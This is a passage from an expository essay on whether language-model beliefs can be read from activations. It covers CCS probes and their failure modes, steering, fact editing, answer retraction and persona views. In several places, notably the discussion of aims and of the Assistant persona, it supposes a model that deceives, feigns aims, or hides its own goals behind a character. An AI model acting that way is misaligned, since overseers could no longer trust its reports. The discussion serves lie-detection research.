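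To answer a question, the method averages y and 1 − n and outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.5. But the last two rows of the table have the same total, so training cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one, so the method can't score below 50%. They also suggest a way to tell which end is which without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends, exactly one of them is true, so a sentence asserting both must be false, and the end where it lands means "false".

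The readings of a CCS probe are not credences. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that readings of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation give a loss of 0.16, while readings of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001, whatever the model's own credence. If the model's credence were 0.6, a probe that reported it accurately would have 1,600 times the loss of one that exaggerated it to 0.99. The Brier score penalizes exaggeration, but calculating it requires the right answers, which CCS was designed to do without. At best, CCS shows whether the model treats a statement as true or false, but not how confident it is.

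### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for favouring one answer over the other, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

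Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers, and the result doesn't establish that the model still knew the right answers.

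Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method with no consistency penalty. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the first principal component. This method was right 70.1% of the time, only about one point less than CCS. From the start, this small gap seemed to count against the theory.

### Any yes-or-no feature can score perfectly

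The first theorem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two penalties do not favour truth, because any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the best possible score.

Any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question contains the letter "c", can be used to build a probe that minimizes both penalties. If h is 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, the probe gives h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The consistency penalty is (h + 1 − h − 1)², which is 0. The confidence penalty is also 0, because one of the two outputs is always 0. Penalties cannot be negative, so no probe can do better. With the letter "c" as the feature, the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for "Are cats mammals?" and 0 for "Are dogs mammals?"

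The second theorem covers real probes, whose readings are rarely exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same penalty. It replaces each reading r with 1 − r on the questions where the original probe gives an unwanted answer, and keeps the other readings unchanged.

Suppose the original readings are y = 0.8 and n = 0.3, a "yes", and they are replaced with 0.2 and 0.7, a "no". The consistency penalty is 0.01 in both cases. Burns and colleagues' confidence penalty would change from 0.09 to 0.04, but only because it is lower when a reading is near 0 and not when one is near 1. That bias had no good reason behind it, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it by squaring the smallest of y, n, 1 − y and 1 − n. That number is 0.2 both before and after the replacement, so the corrected penalty stays at 0.04.

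Neither theorem shows that training will find one of these arbitrary probes. A linear probe can detect only features that the model's activations represent along some direction, and there may be no direction for the letter "c". Where several features are available, which one the probe picks up depends on factors such as the prompt, the model and the training algorithm. A defender of CCS can therefore accept both theorems and still expect that truth will usually be the most prominent yes-or-no feature available. Farquhar and colleagues went on to test this claim on real models.

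### What training finds

They used three models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and changed only the wording of the prompts. In each setting they trained 50 CCS probes, differing only in their random starting values. They also ran the principal-component method and one that sorts the differences into two clusters.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the methods on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. All the methods classified the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50% when they were added. The two simpler methods now detected which word came at the end, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels could still classify the reviews, so the model still represented whether a review was positive, but this was no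 longer the most prominent difference.

The next experiment used a more natural cue than "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion that the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a version of the T5 model that had extra training to follow instructions, this happened only after the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

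The experiment doesn't establish that these probes found Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears once or twice in the prompt. Because the prompt includes a statement that everyone copies Alice, the probes could also be detecting which answer the text leads a reader to expect.

**Alice's implied opinion.** The task was to pick the topic of a short text. The prompt began with examples in which Alice's dislike of capitalism led her to answer wrongly when the topic was a company, while she answered correctly on other topics. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer. This is the weakest of the results. The instruction-trained T5 did not show the effect, and Laurito,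 Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three other models.

Farquhar and colleagues next gave Chinchilla questions that invite common misconceptions. All the label-free methods did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. They argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects what a model knows. That seems too strong, because Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating whether the text is true, and an instruction to be careful could well make it do so. The result does show that researchers have to choose a prompt, and that the theory behind CCS doesn't help them choose.

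Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In every case that Farquhar and colleagues checked, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) and the principal-component method, which ignores consistency, agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. They conclude that the consistency condition has little effect.

The comparison is somewhat imperfect. Laurito and colleagues show that the differences within pairs vary most along directions where the two activations are both large and opposite in sign. A method that looks for the directions of greatest variation therefore favors a kind of consistency, even though consistency is not an explicit part of its objective.

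Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran a more direct test by removing one penalty at a time. They used five datasets on which CCS works well with Llama 2 7B, with average accuracy between 87% and 100%. Probes trained with only the confidence penalty still averaged between 81% and 100%. Probes trained with only the consistency penalty averaged between 60% and 70%, and two changes designed to stop them from settling on 0.5 for everything did not solve the problem. The confidence penalty pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. The consistency penalty, which was supposed to capture the logic of truth, therefore contributes less than the confidence penalty, which favours prominent features. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reached a similar conclusion by trying other penalties, and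 attributes the success of CCS to the contrast pairs.

### A replication with plain sentences

Most of Burns and colleagues' contrast pairs were long prompts about reviews, articles and stories. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", which are closer to the idea that motivated it. They used the same LLaMA 30B model and the same facts about science and companies as in their negation test of labelled probes.

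| Layer (of 60) | Total penalty | Accuracy | Average reading, plain sentences | Average reading, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

These probes were excellent by the method's own standard, but their accuracy across training runs was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. As the last two columns show, the probes in layers 56 and 60 gave nearly every plain sentence a reading close to 1 and nearly every negated sentence a reading close to 0. They were detecting the word "not", which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. In layer 52, the probes achieved a low penalty in some other way that also had nothing to do with truth.

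CCS sometimes works on simple sentences. Schouten and Bloem report about 99% accuracy for statements about which country a city is in, using a smaller model and a linear probe. The probes in the table had an extra layer, which gave them more ways to pick out the negations. But a researcher without labels would see only the penalty, and couldn't tell from a penalty of 0.003 that anything had gone wrong.

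### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues explain how "Banana" could distract a probe in the first place, which is puzzling because both texts in a pair end with the same word. Their answer is that models sometimes represent combinations of features. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations:

| Text contains | Number | After subtracting the overall average | After subtracting the average for that word |
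|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| negative, Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| positive, Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative, Shed | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Within each pair this number flips, as truth does. Its average over all the "positive" texts is 0, so the usual step of subtracting that average does not change it. Averaging the "Banana" and "Shed" texts separately before subtracting removes it.

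A researcher won't usually know what the distraction is, so Laurito and colleagues let an algorithm form the groups. It averages the two activations in each pair, which should hide any information about which text is true, and groups pairs with similar averages. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% in the random-words experiment, and from 56% to 77% when the prompt stated Alice's opinion. The grouping did not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions generally had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, for example, stating Alice's opinion reduced the accuracy of most probes to chance, but only a few probes predicted her opinion.

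Schouten and Bloem fix a different fault in CCS: its accuracy on some datasets depends heavily on the random starting values, and on one it ranged from 49% to 90%. They point out that consistency means little along a direction where the activations hardly vary, because every reading is close to 0.5 and any two add up to about 1. Their version looks for directions where the sum of the two activations in a pair is small relative to how much activations vary. It needs no random start, and it returns a ranked list of directions instead of a single probe.

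The list of directions can show that a dataset contains more than one contrast. CCS does little better than chance on a set of questions that ask for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem found that the top direction for these questions separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, while using the second direction gave the right answer 70% of the time. This diagnosis is useful, but they had to read examples to identify the first direction and consult the labels to identify the second.

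The most demanding recent test found that the basic problem remains. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They also tested the methods on political statements that were true or false and leaned left or right. Almost every method sorted these statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

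Canavan and colleagues saw the same failure with CCS, with direct questions to the model, and with a probe trained with labels on an easier task. Their models lacked the later training that makes a chatbot, and that training might have helped with the direct questions.

CCS subtracts averages, which makes sense if about half the questions have the answer "yes". Canavan and colleagues also found that CCS did much worse when every solution in its training set was correct. When they mixed maths problems with political value judgments, all the label-free methods were about as confident about the value judgments as about the maths. CCS's confidence is unsurprising, because its training penalises doubt.

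### Would more logic help?

Negation is only one logical rule, and Burns and colleagues themselves suggested adding others. The obvious reply to all these failures is that more rules would leave truth as the only candidate.

Levinstein and Herrmann explain why negation alone is not enough. Let x be any sentence and let P mean that x is widely believed. Then

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

because the second claim is just the denial of the first. So a probe can read "true and widely believed" from a plain sentence, read "false or not widely believed" from its negation, and pass the test every time.

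The sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born on an even-numbered day" is true (the date was 12 February), but few people know it. The probe gives 0 for the sentence and 1 for its negation, so the two values add up to 1. This works only because the probe reads different things from the two sentences. A probe that tested both for "true and widely believed" would give 0 each time and fail. On well-known facts, even this simpler probe passes, because truth and popular opinion coincide.

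Adding more coherence rules does exclude more of the properties that a probe could be tracking instead of truth. According to the laws of probability, if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities must add up to the probability that one or the other is true. Almost everyone would agree that Lincoln was born on an odd-numbered or an even-numbered day, but almost nobody has a view about which. A probe that tracked whether a claim is both true and widely believed would therefore give 1 to the combined claim and 0 to each of its parts, which violates the rule. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that requiring the full laws of probability would rule out some properties, but they argue that it would not come close to isolating truth.

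Farquhar and colleagues describe the rival that is hardest to remove, somebody else's beliefs. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow, and represents Alice as having a credence of 0.2. The model's credence that it will stay dry should then be 0.3, and the credence it attributes to Alice should be 0.8, so both sets of numbers obey the rule for negation. If Alice is a careful thinker, both will also obey any other coherence rule, because the laws of probability constrain how credences fit together but don't determine their values. The theory-of-mind experiments described earlier suggest that models do represent what other people think.

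A strict coherence test may fail to separate a model's own beliefs from its representations of what other people believe. Such a test might reject the beliefs of real people because they are inconsistent, but the model's own beliefs may be inconsistent too, in which case the test would reject both. It might also favour the beliefs of a fictional character who never contradicts himself, such as a detective.

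Researchers have added rules anyway, with more modest aims. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) extends CCS from yes-or-no questions to putting items in order. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) considers many attempts at the same problem and requires the readings to agree for attempts that reach the same answer. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check whether accepting a statement goes together with rejecting its opposite. They apply this to pairs of harmful and harmless claims about social groups, in 16 models. If the readings for "yes" are 0.85 for a claim and 0.88 for its opposite, and the readings for "no" are 0.15 and 0.12, their contradiction score is

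0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 ≈ 0.77

whereas a model that clearly accepts one and rejects the other scores close to 0. As a control they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in the models that had separated the claims well, so in those models the probe's readings had depended on the negation. Sadiekh and colleagues use the scores to measure how coherent a probe's readings are, and do not claim that coherence makes the readings beliefs. With claims like these, a probe that tracked what is acceptable to say could score as well as one that tracked truth.

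Another reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model may have only a handful of features as coherent as truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since a model trained on the internet would benefit from representing the opinions of political groups, cultures, believers in various superstitions and many famous people. Nobody has counted these features, but even if there were only two, researchers would need some reason other than coherence to choose between them.

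## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose the uncle whose share tips are always wrong has a niece, and she is the one who reverses them. Her forecasts pass a simple coherence test. If he gives a rise a probability of 0.8 and no rise 0.2, reversing them gives 0.2 and 0.8, which still add up to 1. But her forecasts are not his beliefs because, as Levinstein and Herrmann explain, he buys shares based on his own forecasts, and hers play no part in his decisions.

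A probe could find the right activation but read it backwards, labelling a statement false when the activation represents it as true. Researchers can try to check for this by changing the activation and watching what the model does.

### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of a text. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

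A successful probe is enough to show that the activations contain information about whether a sentence is true. If half the sentences in a set are true, there is one bit of uncertainty about each sentence before seeing the activations. If the probe's average loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence, is 0.3 bits, then the activations remove at least 0.7 bits of that uncertainty on average.

To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher erases it and checks whether the model does its task worse. Erasing it means changing the activation so that probe readings become less certain. For example, moving a reading from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the uncertainty from about 0.29 bits to one bit. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information, so Harding requires the change to raise the uncertainty of every accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

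The change must also not affect other properties. Suppose a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" to complete "The man with the children ... at us". A researcher erases the information about which nouns are plural, and the model can no longer choose. This could be because the model was using that information, or because the change also disrupted its analysis of the sentence, including which noun is the subject.

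Harding includes the possibility of error because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. A model might reject the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. If so, correcting the activation should correct the judgment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three conditions to a network that compares inputs and suggests that the network may give a wrong output because part of it misrepresents two different inputs as the same.

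Others doubt that this condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and leaves the condition out. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for belief, because any state that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. This objection matters more for belief than for grammar. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are", and there is little else to check. But someone who believes a bridge is closed might take another route, warn a friend or cancel a delivery. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require the model to rely on the state "in a role appropriate for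 belief", which covers much more than one task.

### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark tested whether Llama 2 uses their truth directions. They gave the model two labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is: FALSE", followed by a new statement for it to label. They shifted the activations at the end of the new statement along a truth direction, far enough that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. If the later layers rely on that direction, the model should label false statements TRUE.

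Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect of the shift on false statements is

(D after the shift − D before it) / (D for true statements − D before the shift)

Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises D for the false statements to 0.52. The increase is 1.12 and the original gap is 1.4, so the effect is 1.12/1.4, or 0.8. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels the shifted statements TRUE as confidently as it does true statements. The same calculation in reverse gives the effect of making true statements look false.

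| Sentences used to find the direction | Fitting method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

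The directions in the first two rows came from sentences about cities but changed answers about Spanish words, so their influence extends beyond one subject. Probes fitted with logistic regression, a standard method for linear probes, were about as accurate on the Spanish statements as those based on the difference of averages. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction had less than half the effect on false statements that the difference of averages had. An accurate probe can evidently read truth along a direction that the model hardly uses.

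The result in the last row is harder to explain. That direction came from text with likely or unlikely endings, not from true and false statements, and it classifies truth badly. Shifting activations along it still made the model call many false statements true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are so closely correlated for the Spanish statements (0.95), but they leave the question open. Changing the output does not show what a direction represents, as with the Othello network, where interventions worked with both sets of labels.

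### Umbrellas and record players

Another reason for caution about these results is that the prompt asks the model to write TRUE or FALSE, so a state that meant "TRUE is the label to give here" would pass the test. A belief should also affect the model's choices when the prompt doesn't mention truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that someone doesn't want to get wet, then asking whether that person should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day. The model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model recommends the newspaper, which gives at least some protection. In their other example, a customer who wants to save money is choosing between similar record players at $50 and $75. When the researcher pushes the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the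 model recommends the $75 one as the cheaper option.

Results like these would be better evidence because the model would have to combine the altered belief with the person's wishes to reach a decision. Changing a state that controlled only the words TRUE and FALSE would not affect whether the person goes out with a newspaper over their head.

The experiment is hard to carry out, though. The prompt never states that umbrellas keep people dry, so there is no such sentence whose activation a researcher could shift. If the researcher added the sentence and shifted its activation, the model might treat it as a false remark by the user and still recommend the umbrella. Shifting every activation in the answer might also affect what the model takes to be true about newspapers. A more direct approach is to change the standing belief, which requires changing the weights.

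### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Before Meng and colleagues moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they looked for the part of the network that held the original fact. Their method, causal tracing, measures which activations can restore an answer after the researcher has disrupted it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model completed with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researcher then keeps the noisy prompt but copies back the original activations at one token, from a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rose to 0.462, those activations would have restored half of what was lost:

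(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

Meng and colleagues found large average effects in early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. They used this result to choose where to edit (layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J), and the edits worked. They seemed to have found where the model stored its beliefs.

Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 individual facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each one, for example by making the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

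Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, which may have left too few failures for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, yet tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The experiments used short factual prompts and two models that are small by today's standards, so larger models may behave differently.

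Their proposed explanation is "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Someone can redirect a parcel to Sweden by changing its label at any depot along the route, no matter which depot printed the original. Similarly, a successful edit at layer 6 shows that layer 6 can control the answer, but not that the belief was there before the edit. Causal tracing doesn't show that a belief is confined to the layers it identifies, either. There may be no single place where the belief is, which would be consistent with Lewis's view of beliefs.

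A successful edit also doesn't necessarily change a whole belief. Chalmers points out that this kind of editing seems to depend on particular words, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately. An edit can still help test whether the model uses what the probe reads, but the relevant evidence is how much of the model's other behaviour changes with it.

### Taking back an answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when models retract, without being asked, an answer they have just given. A model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, even though it may correctly say Chicago when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia collected mistakes that three models could have recognised in this way, and let each model continue writing after its wrong answer. The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers,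 depending on the model and the type of question.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to ordinary factual questions, with no retractions in the training data. The probes were poor at separating the models' own right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers a model would take back.

The researchers then shifted the activations at the last token of the answer. Pushing towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including many correct ones, and pushing towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero. The push also changed what the models did before reaching a verdict. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time. This rose to 99% after a push towards "right" and fell to 0.2% after a push towards "wrong", which tended to make the model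 add details such as the person's birthplace. In some maths problems where Llama had made a mistake partway through, a push towards "wrong" at that point led it to the correct final answer 20% of the time. A person who suddenly doubted an answer might behave similarly.

Yang and Jia call this reading the model's momentary belief. It does well on use, since nobody asked the model for a verdict and the probes were not trained on retractions. But it does badly on accuracy, on questions where the model's other replies show that it has the right information. Perhaps the reading is an active judgment that conflicts with a standing belief, as when someone gives a wrong name with complete confidence but would get it right if asked differently.

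The direction might instead represent how committed a model is to what it just said. A model usually has more reason to stand by correct answers, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers could detect commitment. Yang and Jia found that the probe predicted retraction much better than the model's uncertainty did, but a model could be committed to an answer without being certain of it.

Training can make a probe's readings more accurate while the model continues to use what the probe reads. After Yang and Jia trained Llama to reject its wrong answers, it retracted 85% of its wrong answers to the questions about politicians and similar people. The original direction still controlled retraction, and the probe's readings matched the facts more closely than before training.

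### Paris against New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) include use in their definition of a belief, which is a representation of a concept that emerges in response to a prompt and guides the model's reply. Such a belief is "not necessarily what the model holds to be true". They were testing a proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to act on beliefs that it monitors and updates, but they do not claim that models are conscious.

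In a typical prompt, the user says that according to Encyclopaedia Britannica the capital of France is New York, and then asks what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before it answers. To measure how strongly each city features in this reasoning, the researchers take an activation and copy it into a separate run of the model on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of x. The activation scores 1 for Paris if the model then mentions Paris, and 0 otherwise. The "dominance" of Paris is the average of these scores across layers and tokens, and the dominance of New York is calculated the same way.

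The table gives the dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one, as a median over 300 questions of this kind.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
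| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The model tended to give the more dominant answer. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified the other candidate during the reasoning, the model's relative preference between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is a fairly weak test, because the preference can move without changing the answer, but they report that the intervention could also change the final answer.

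The measure responded more to Britannica than to Reddit, as a belief should. But in both models the instructions about whom to trust made a bigger difference than the source did (0.48 compared with 0.18 in Gemma, and 0.14 compared with 0.07 in Llama). Since an instruction to defer to the user is not evidence about France, the measure seems to detect acceptance as well as any belief. A barrister shows acceptance in this sense by proceeding as if a client were innocent. The measure also detects concepts rather than propositions, so a model could score highly for New York while rejecting it. Averaging over the whole response reduces this problem but does not remove it.

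Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues can reply that they set out to study what guides a model's answers, whether or not the model takes it to be true. That is reasonable to study, but it isn't enough for a lie detector, because when a model knowingly gives a false answer, some representation of that answer presumably guides its output too.

### What does the uncle want?

We can infer the uncle's beliefs from his purchases only because we assume that he wants to make money. Suppose nobody knows what he wants, and he keeps buying shares that fall. His purchases could mean that he wants to get rich but forecasts very badly, or that he forecasts perfectly and is trying to leave nothing to his heirs.

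Herrmann and Levinstein identify this as the difficulty with use. True beliefs help an honest model to inform people and a deceptive model to mislead them, but the two models will say different things. Let b be 1 if a model takes a statement to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false. Let a be 1 if the model aims to be honest and −1 if it aims to deceive. If 1 stands for "yes" and −1 for "no", the model's answer is

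a × b

An honest model that accepts the statement and a deceptive model that rejects it both answer "yes". If a researcher reverses the state b, both answer "no". The intervention shows that b affects the answer, but it doesn't show which value of b means "true", and building a lie detector requires knowing that.

If a model is right about most simple facts, the end where true sentences cluster probably means "true", whatever the model says. This rule would give the wrong answer for the uncle, but a model that was wrong about everything would probably do badly at most tasks. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to consider both the information a probe finds and how the model uses it.

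Researchers can also state the aim in the prompt, as Herrmann and Levinstein do in their rain and record player examples, and then change that aim. For example, one customer might want to spend as little as possible, while another wants the most expensive gift.

| State in the model | Recommendation for the thrifty customer | Recommendation for the generous customer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes "75 is bigger than 50" to be true | $50 player | $75 player |
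| Takes "75 is bigger than 50" to be false | $75 player | $50 player |
| Is set to recommend the first player listed | $50 player | $50 player |
| Is set to recommend the second player listed | $75 player | $75 player |

Reversing a belief about the numbers should change the two recommendations in opposite directions, while reversing a plan to name a particular player should change them in the same direction. With only the thrifty customer, we couldn't tell the belief from the plan. But the test depends on the model adopting the customer's aim, and a deceptive model might only appear to.

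Researchers can look at performance when a model's aim is harder to specify. Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to do better at its tasks, whatever they are, when its false beliefs become true. A researcher could corrupt a candidate state and see whether the model gets worse at planning journeys or solving maths problems. The mistakes should be ones that the false belief would lead to, such as a route that makes sense only if Lyon is in Spain, because damaging almost any important part of a network might lower performance. Even then, the researcher has to assume that the model was trying to do the task well.

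The remaining option is to work out beliefs and aims together, as Lewis proposed for Karl. Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted the strongest models' answers and decisions from one number per case, which suggests that something like this is possible for behaviour. Several combinations of belief and aim will probably fit any limited set of choices, but testing the same candidate belief under more aims and in more kinds of decision would rule out some of these combinations.

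## Whether a belief is the model's or a character's

Working out beliefs and aims together assumes there is one believer. A language model learns from text by huge numbers of people who disagree with one another, and it can better predict someone's next sentence if it keeps track of what that person thinks. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job and doesn't know that he has been pursuing it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent what Linda believes, what David believes and what is really going on.

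Suppose a character named Linda is sensible and well informed. Her beliefs are mostly true, fit together and cover many subjects, and the model uses its record of them to write her lines. A probe that read this record could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements without detecting anything the model itself believes. The problem extends beyond fiction because the chatbot may also be a character.

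### The network, the conversation and the persona

After the first phase of training, a network can continue almost any text. Developers then train it to write the replies of a helpful assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this mainly refines the network's picture of one character, which they call the Assistant. They think that attributing beliefs to the network may be a mistake, but that attributing them to the Assistant is as sensible as attributing them to Linda.

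On this view the network resembles an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better or may be wrong too. A probe of the author's knowledge could tell these cases apart. But the Assistant's beliefs will usually match the network's, because developers train the Assistant to say true things. A probe might therefore track what the Assistant believes instead of what is true, and tests on settled facts can't show which. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant as a means to them. If it does, a lie detector that read only the Assistant's beliefs could miss the most dangerous deception.

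Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play describes a chatbot's behaviour better than human-like mental states do. Shanahan also suggests that a system can play a distribution of characters at once. For example, if a story's opening doesn't show whether the narrator is honest, a good prediction has to allow for both. There may then be no single speaker whose beliefs a probe could read.

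"Role-play" can mean several things, though. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes the view that a model really has a persona's mental states from the views that it simulates the persona or only generates a fictional character. If the persona is fictional, a probe finds the information the model uses to write the character, and nobody has the belief. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, complain that researchers apply such views inconsistently and that their predictions are unclear.

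In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. He rejects the network, because it stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation may move from a server in New York to another in Texas, and a single chip handles several conversations at once. He concludes that the user is talking to a thread, the processing tied to one conversation's memory, which continues even if the company switches models partway through. He credits the thread with "quasi-beliefs", which require only that it behaves in a way people can interpret as believing.

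Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define belief by prediction, much as Dennett does. Their condition, as Smolin and Wilder quote it, is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that a whole network is too inconsistent to meet this condition. They attribute beliefs to the model as it runs in a single conversation, where they expect it to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals in the prompt.

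Jonathan Birch objects that the steps of a conversation have little in common except the transcript, so the speaker who seems to last through it is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) reject this and locate the character's mind in the conversation instead of the network. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that attention carries much more than words from one token to the next. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab ...", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If a different model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received those two words without the plan, and might have written "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds when the model is switched, while Chalmers counts one thread.

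They also take seriously two views based on personas, by which they mean stable characters that a model returns to. On one, a conversation gets a new mind whenever its persona changes. On the other, a persona is a single mind in all the conversations where it appears. These disagreements affect where a researcher should look:

| Possible holder | Where to point the probe | If a user persuades the chatbot that a bridge has closed |
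|---|---|---|
| The network | Many conversations and roles, keeping only what stays the same | Its beliefs stay the same, because its weights do |
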